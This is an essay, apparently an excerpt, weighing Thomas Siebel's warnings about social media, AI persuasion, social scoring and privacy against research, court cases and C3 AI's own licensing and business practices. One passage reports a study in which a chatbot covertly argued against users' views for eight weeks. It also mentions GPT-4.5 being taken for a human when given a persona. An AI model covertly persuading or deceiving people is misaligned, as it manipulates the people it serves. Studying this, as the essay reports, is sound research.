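American juries have begun to accept that social media does some of the harm Siebel describes. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had harmed a child, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, says she became addicted to the services as a child. In June the judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*).

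In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey became the first of 29 states to take consumer protection claims against Meta to trial (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers makes the final ruling, and the jury only advises her. Jury selection for a trial of Meta and Snap began in October. These cases depend on what the companies knew and how they designed their products, as well as on harm to particular people, so a verdict for one plaintiff is poor evidence about the average teenager.

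Australia went further and banned under-16s from having social media accounts, starting on 10 December 2025. By March, the share of children with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using social media at all had fallen only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The regulator blamed weak age checks. It also found that most children aged 10 to 15 used the services as often as before and that their parents knew less about it, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Study* (2026). Use has changed too little to tell yet whether keeping children off social media improves their health.

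### The slave trade

A 2019 BBC News Arabic investigation may be the source of Siebel's charge about slavery. Reporters posing as a couple new to Kuwait found people selling domestic workers through Instagram and 4Sale, a classified ads app. One seller offered them a 16-year-old girl from Guinea for $3,800. Apple then threatened to remove Facebook's apps from its store. In internal documents that became public in 2021, Facebook admitted that it was "under-enforcing on confirmed abusive activity" involving domestic workers.

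In Asia, criminals have used fake job advertisements on social media to lure people into compounds where they must run online scams. In August 2023 the UN's human rights office estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be trapped in this way.

These investigations show that traffickers use social media to find and sell people. "Primary exchange" is a claim about how much of the trade happens there, and no count seems to support it. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 15.1 million people were in forced labour in Asia and the Pacific in 2021, many of them through debt, recruitment agents or compulsion by the state. Even in the BBC's investigation, much of the trade took place on a classifieds app, which most people would not call social media.

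### Elections

In 2020 Meta let outside academics alter the feeds of consenting American users around the presidential election. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political content, but their political attitudes barely changed. In a study of more than 23,000 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of them and found no measurable effect on polarisation.

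These experiments may understate the harm. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ranked feed showed less of it than usual. Turning off a ranked feed may also not reverse the effects it has already had.

Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this in an experiment on X in 2023, which they published in *Nature* in 2026. Users who switched from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on several issues. Users who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after they switched.

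In another experiment, conducted in the run-up to the 2024 election, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move only posts expressing partisan hatred or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, people's warmth towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, with those shown less of this content becoming warmer. Which posts people see therefore matters, but a two-point shift is far from the collapse of democracy.

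The worst cases come from outside the United States. In 2018 the head of a UN inquiry said social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, where hatred of the Rohingya minority spread on Facebook before the army drove hundreds of thousands of them out. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner of the first round, though nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed.

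### Real and fake news

In 2023 Siebel predicted that AI would make it "absolutely impossible to distinguish between real news and fake news" (Allen, 2023, *C3 AI's Thomas Siebel on How Generative AI Applies to Business Apps*). He also told SiliconANGLE that people "tend to believe what they see on their screens", even if they pretend to be sceptical.

Siebel was close to right if people have only the text, picture or clip to go on. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 studies with about 86,000 participants. They told real from fake correctly 62% of the time for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, when guessing would give 50%. None of these results was reliably better than chance. In a Microsoft quiz reported in 2025, more than 12,500 people correctly classified images as real or AI-generated 62% of the time. Jones and Bergen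 (2025) had people chat with a person and a machine for five minutes and then pick the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a persona.

But readers can usually check who published a news story and whether other outlets confirm it. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Her campaign quickly denied it, and she won easily.

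Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no meaningful evidence that AI disinformation or deepfakes changed the results of the British, French or European elections of 2024. They counted 16 viral cases in the British election and 11 in the French and European elections.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterms, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Republicans spent about 90% of this but fared worse than the polls had predicted. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that the advertisements did little. This is weak evidence, because polls go wrong for many reasons and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

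Labeling AI-written messages is unlikely to help much. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy were just as persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written, even though most people believed the label.

### Can AI persuade people without their noticing?

Chatbots can now argue with each person individually, which a ranked feed cannot do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters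 did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and answered in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its replies to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The effect also faded over time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

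All of these people had agreed to a conversation meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to Siebel's fear in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 points.

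The chatbots were most persuasive when people knew they were in an argument and paid attention to it, which counts against Siebel's picture of software that works on the emotional brain without people noticing. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, also suggests that the content of the argument matters. In its experiments, a chatbot that gave only facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points, while one told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse. Tailoring messages to the individual, the great fear after Cambridge Analytica, "did not do very much" in a study of more than 42,000 people that Simon (2026) describes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

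Still, Velez and colleagues tested one chatbot on one policy, and the subject may not have come up often. Their result provides little evidence about recommender systems, which can influence people by choosing what they see for hours a day over many years. The experiments on X suggest that choosing what people see can shift opinion without any argument from a machine.

Open persuasion is dangerous in its own way because its claims may be false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People who had heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think the other side had lied to them.

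## Would his remedies protect privacy, and does his company meet his own standard?

Siebel fears social scoring more than any other harm from governments. On Fox Business he predicted that AI ratings would decide who may board a plane, buy insurance, vote or attend college. He said that China does this today and that the United States will follow.

China does less than he suggests. In his 2023 book *Social Credit*, the China researcher Vincent Brussee describes a patchwork of records, many of them about whether companies obey regulations, with no national score for individuals. Some cities have given residents points for good conduct, usually with small rewards. The part that affects ordinary people most is a court blacklist of those who could pay a legal debt but have not. People on it can't buy plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets or expensive insurance products, or send their children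 to costly private schools. Officials counted 17.5 million blocked attempts to buy plane tickets in 2018. Siebel is right about flying and partly right about insurance and education, but these penalties mostly follow from a court judgment rather than from software that rates a person's character.

The United States has no general score either. But Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and to revoke the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. This plan is closer to Siebel's prediction than China's debtor list is, because students could be forced to leave college based on software's assessment of their opinions.

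### The request to find "extremists"

Siebel says an official in Washington once wanted something similar for the whole population. In the version Hi-Network transcribed, the official handed the meeting over to a civilian adviser with a doctorate in behavioural psychology, whose questions made Siebel increasingly uncomfortable. Her third question was whether C3 AI's system could identify "extremists" in the United States. Siebel wondered what an extremist was ("Maybe a white male Christian?") and told her she was talking to the wrong people.

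A year later he told Runtime that the question came from "as senior a person as there is, almost" in the government, and did not mention an adviser. Both accounts could be true if the adviser was speaking for her boss. Siebel has not named the official, the department or the administration, and nobody else seems to have confirmed the meeting.

He had good reason to refuse. A model that predicts pump failures learns from records of past failures, but no such record exists of who is an extremist. Officials would have to pick the examples, and the software would find people similar to the ones they picked. Even with a clear definition, most of the people it flagged would be innocent. If 26,000 of 260 million American adults were planning violence, and a model caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, it would flag 23,400 people correctly and about 2.6 million wrongly.

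Police in China's Xinjiang region have used such a system. In one week of June 2017, their data platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to internal documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The police sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges.

### Deletion within 24 hours

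One of Siebel's remedies is a right to be forgotten, meaning a legal right to have an organisation erase the personal data it holds about you. He told Runtime that a social media company should have 24 hours to erase a user's records on request. He said its chief executive should go to jail if it failed, and that "you only have to do that one time and everybody will comply".

The European Union's data protection law has included a right to erasure since 2018. California's Delete Act covers data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send a single deletion request to every registered broker through a state website, and the brokers had to start acting on these requests in August.

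| | Siebel's proposal | EU right to erasure | California's Delete Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must delete | Social media companies | Most organisations, with exceptions | Data brokers |
| Deadline | 24 hours | One month, or three for complex requests | Up to 90 days: brokers collect requests at least every 45 days, then have 45 days to delete |
| Maximum penalty | Jail for the chief executive | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher | $200 per request for each day of delay |

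The Delete Act does not cover the data that Facebook collects from its own users. Californians have an older right to have that data deleted, normally within 45 days.

Siebel's deadline would be hard to meet safely. A company has to check that a request comes from the account's owner, or a hacker could permanently erase someone's photos and messages. It also has to find the copies in its backups. Siebel's own company, C3 AI, allows more time in a different setting. Its licence for *C3 Generative AI* (2023) keeps a departing customer's data available for 30 days before deletion.

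Jailing executives has a precedent in American law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for a chief executive who wilfully certifies false financial reports. But fines can also frighten companies. A data broker that ignored 100,000 deletion requests from Californians for 30 days could owe $600 million.

Even if a company deletes a record quickly, any model already trained on it will still reflect that data. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model, and each record slightly affects many of them, so engineers can't just find one person's data and remove it. The surest method is to retrain the model without that record, which can be very expensive. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule and colleagues, describes a less expensive method, which trains separate models on separate slices of the data and combines their answers. Engineers then have to retrain only the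 model that used the deleted record, but they must set up the system this way from the start.

A regulator can also order a company to destroy the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face recognition software on its users' pictures and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts.

Companies can also infer facts about a person from other people's data. Erlich and colleagues (2018) searched a DNA database of 1.28 million people and estimated that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Such a match can often help identify someone who never gave a sample. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) studied 13,905 Twitter users and estimated that the posts of a person's contacts alone could provide up to 95% of the accuracy possible in predicting that person's posts.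 Similarly, an insurer could train a disease model on data from people who never asked for their data to be deleted, then use it on an applicant who did, as long as the applicant still had to answer health questions.

Deletion would do even less about government scoring, because Siebel aims his rule at social media companies. The European right to deletion has exceptions for official tasks, and the Delete Act does not cover public agencies. The Act could still help indirectly, since American intelligence agencies buy data from brokers.

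### Laws against harmful uses

Siebel's other remedy addresses his fears more directly. He told Runtime that nobody can stop data collection, so the law should forbid using data to perpetuate social bias, create a public health hazard or interfere in democratic processes. He had described a similar approach to TechRadar years earlier. People click "I agree" on terms that let companies do almost anything with their data, so he wanted one standard set of terms for everybody, and criminal prosecution of any company that used the data in other ways.

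Laws of this kind explain how he could insist in the 2020 podcast that Moore reported on that government must regulate, and still call new agencies useless. Legislators forbid an act, and prosecutors or injured people take offenders to court, without anyone inspecting software in advance. The United States has had such laws for decades. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lists the purposes for which a company may obtain someone's credit report. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may not discriminate by race or sex, and it must give specific reasons when it refuses a loan, even if complicated software made the decision. Existing agencies help enforce both laws, so this approach still requires officials who understand the technology.

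The EU has gone further. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned social scoring by governments and companies when it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to penalties in an unrelated part of life. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. These bans restrict specific uses of AI and address two of the harms Siebel fears most, yet in 2023 he told Fortune India that the proposed Act was "nearly incomprehensible" and would lead to years of litigation. His complaint fits the Act's long requirements for high-risk systems better than its short list of bans.

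Siebel acknowledged to TechRadar that privacy rules might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing without the doctors' consent. The law restricted a use of data, much as Siebel proposes, and the court held that it unlawfully restricted speech. Bans on discriminatory decisions are easier to defend, because refusing someone a loan or a job is conduct rather than speech.

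### The case against an AI regulator

Siebel rejects a regulator for AI models because there are too many to inspect and even their makers cannot explain them. He asked Runtime how an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, could examine the "millions of algorithms" that people produce every year.

He made a similar case against California's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models, and Siebel told Confino that the board would take "approximately forever" to decide whether a model was safe. He also said, "We're going to criminalize science." A spokesman for the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that developers would not need approval for their models. They would report to the attorney general on how they were complying, and the board would approve guidance and rules for auditors.

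Siebel's arguments don't work well against this bill. It covered only models that cost at least $100 million to develop, so officials would have dealt with a small number of models, not millions. They could also have tested a model without being able to explain how it works. The FDA approves some drugs based on trial results even though nobody fully understands how the drugs work, and Siebel accepts the use of an opaque network to tell a MiG from a 737.

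Siebel's company, C3 AI, is more optimistic than he is about inspecting AI models. Its *Responsible AI* page advertises tools that let compliance teams "easily audit the entire model or prediction". The tools trace a prediction back to its data and estimate how much each input contributed. That can help someone check a loan decision or a warning about a pump, but it does not explain how a large language model works internally. The sales page and Siebel's claim therefore do not flatly contradict each other.

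Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data. His objection is close to Siebel's preference for regulating uses. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It created no board to oversee models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

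Siebel's alternative to SB 1047, as Confino summarises it, was to make it illegal to publish models that could facilitate crimes, cause large-scale health hazards, interfere in democratic processes or collect users' personal information. Existing courts and the Department of Justice would enforce the law. Almost any capable model could help somebody commit a crime, so taken literally, the law would ban much of the industry and do more to "criminalize science" than the bill he opposed.

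Even if nobody can explain a model, a court could convict its publisher based on what the model did and what the company knew about the danger. But prosecutors would need records of the company's tests to prove what it knew. Siebel complained that SB 1047 would make developers keep detailed logs of training and testing, yet his own law would depend on those records. Courts also tend to act after the damage, which may be tolerable for a biased loan decision but not for an attack on the power grid.

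His proposal on personal information is also hard to reconcile with his comment to Runtime five months earlier that data collection is "unstoppable". Perhaps he meant that chatbots should not gather facts about their users, but that companies and governments would inevitably keep pooling the records they already had. He does not seem to have explained the difference.

The law has stopped some data collection. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect face scans, and lets people sue companies that don't. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case, and in November 2021 it announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people.

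### C3 AI's own limits

Siebel says companies often fail to regulate themselves, but he offers his own refusals of work as examples of ethical conduct. He admits these refusals may have protected nobody. At EmTech he said a competitor would do the extremist work "in a heartbeat", and he told Runtime he thought "the next guy in the door said yes". His account therefore supports the case for a law more than the case for trusting C3 AI.

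If his account is true, though, the company gave up business by refusing. The Army personnel system alone would have been a large job, and C3 AI was losing money.

Much of C3 AI's government work fits his rule about physical systems. At EmTech he mentioned aircraft maintenance, military logistics and dashboards for Special Operations Command. Other work involves people more directly. *Fortune India* lists the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for security clearances, among the company's customers, without describing the work. A British government catalogue offers *C3 Generative AI* to "intelligence teams" for searching their data and reports, at £200,000 a unit per quarter. C3 AI has also sold software that lets police search records from several agencies at once. None of this is social scoring, but these customers have powers over people that an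 oil company does not.

When Runtime asked whether C3 AI prohibits customers from using its technology for facial recognition or weapons targeting, Siebel did not answer yes or no. He said the government was sensitive about ethics and that C3 AI turns down troubling requests, then told the Army story. The clearest general limit he has described is the one he gave Kell, that C3 AI will not do business with countries such as China and Russia because they would misuse the technology. But a month earlier he had told *Fortune India* that "every state is a totalitarian state that wants to control its population". If he believes that, refusing to deal with certain countries is not enough to prevent misuse.

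His proposals also suit his company fairly well. A deletion rule for social media companies would have little effect on C3 AI, which sells software to organisations. When the Fox Business host said he was "a little shocked" to hear a chief executive praise people who might regulate him, Siebel pointed out that Newsom's order contained "no regulation on A.I. companies". Still, some of his proposals would affect C3 AI's customers, including a ban on using data to perpetuate bias and civilian oversight of sensitive military uses.

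The company's new business model makes his personal refusals less useful. According to 24/7 Wall St., he called the switch to C3 Code the biggest change to the business model since he founded C3 AI. A customer describes an application in plain English, and the software generates the data structure, workflow and screens, according to C3 AI's *Build Enterprise AI Apps with Natural Language*. C3 AI's *C3 Code FAQs* (2026) says customers can develop and deploy applications in hours. An official who wanted a list of extremists might once have had to ask Siebel's engineers to build the system, but with C3 Code the official's own staff could try to build it without telling Siebel what it was for.

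C3 AI can also less easily afford to turn customers away. Its revenue for the quarter to October fell to $53.2 million from $75.1 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *C3.ai Withdraws Fiscal 2027 Full-Year Guidance* (2026). The company withdrew its forecast for the year, and its shares fell 34.5% the next day. C3 Code now starts at $1,000 a month for unlimited users, and C3 AI hopes this pricing will attract more customers and shorten sales cycles. Shorter cycles would leave less time to vet what each customer plans to build.

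A contract could do some of that. C3 AI's (2023) standard licence requires customers to obey the law and forbids them to store or send material that violates other people's privacy rights. The company can suspend customers who break the terms. The licence's list of restrictions bars customers from comparing the software's performance with a rival's, but not from scoring citizens, choosing whom to promote or searching for extremists. Customers are responsible for how they use the software's recommendations. The licence is older than C3 Code, for which C3 AI does not seem to have published separate terms.

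This falls short of the company's own definition of ethical AI. C3 AI's *Ethical AI* calls the law a "minimum threshold" and says that organisations applying ethical AI have "clearly stated policies and well-defined review processes". C3 AI may have an internal review process, but it does not seem to have published a policy on what customers may build.

Other software companies have set rules for how their customers use AI. DataRobot (2026) binds customers and free-trial users to a policy on ethics and use. Treasure Data's *AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) addresses one of Siebel's fears by forbidding customers to let AI price a person's insurance unless a qualified person reviews the result and makes the final decision.

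Some C3 Code customers will have to follow rules set by the company that supplies their language model. C3 AI's licence requires customers to follow the terms of any outside service they connect, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require anyone using its model Claude to obey a usage policy. The 2025 version of that policy bars rating people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent. But C3 AI advertises "no model lock-in", so a customer who objects to one supplier's rules can look for a supplier with looser rules.
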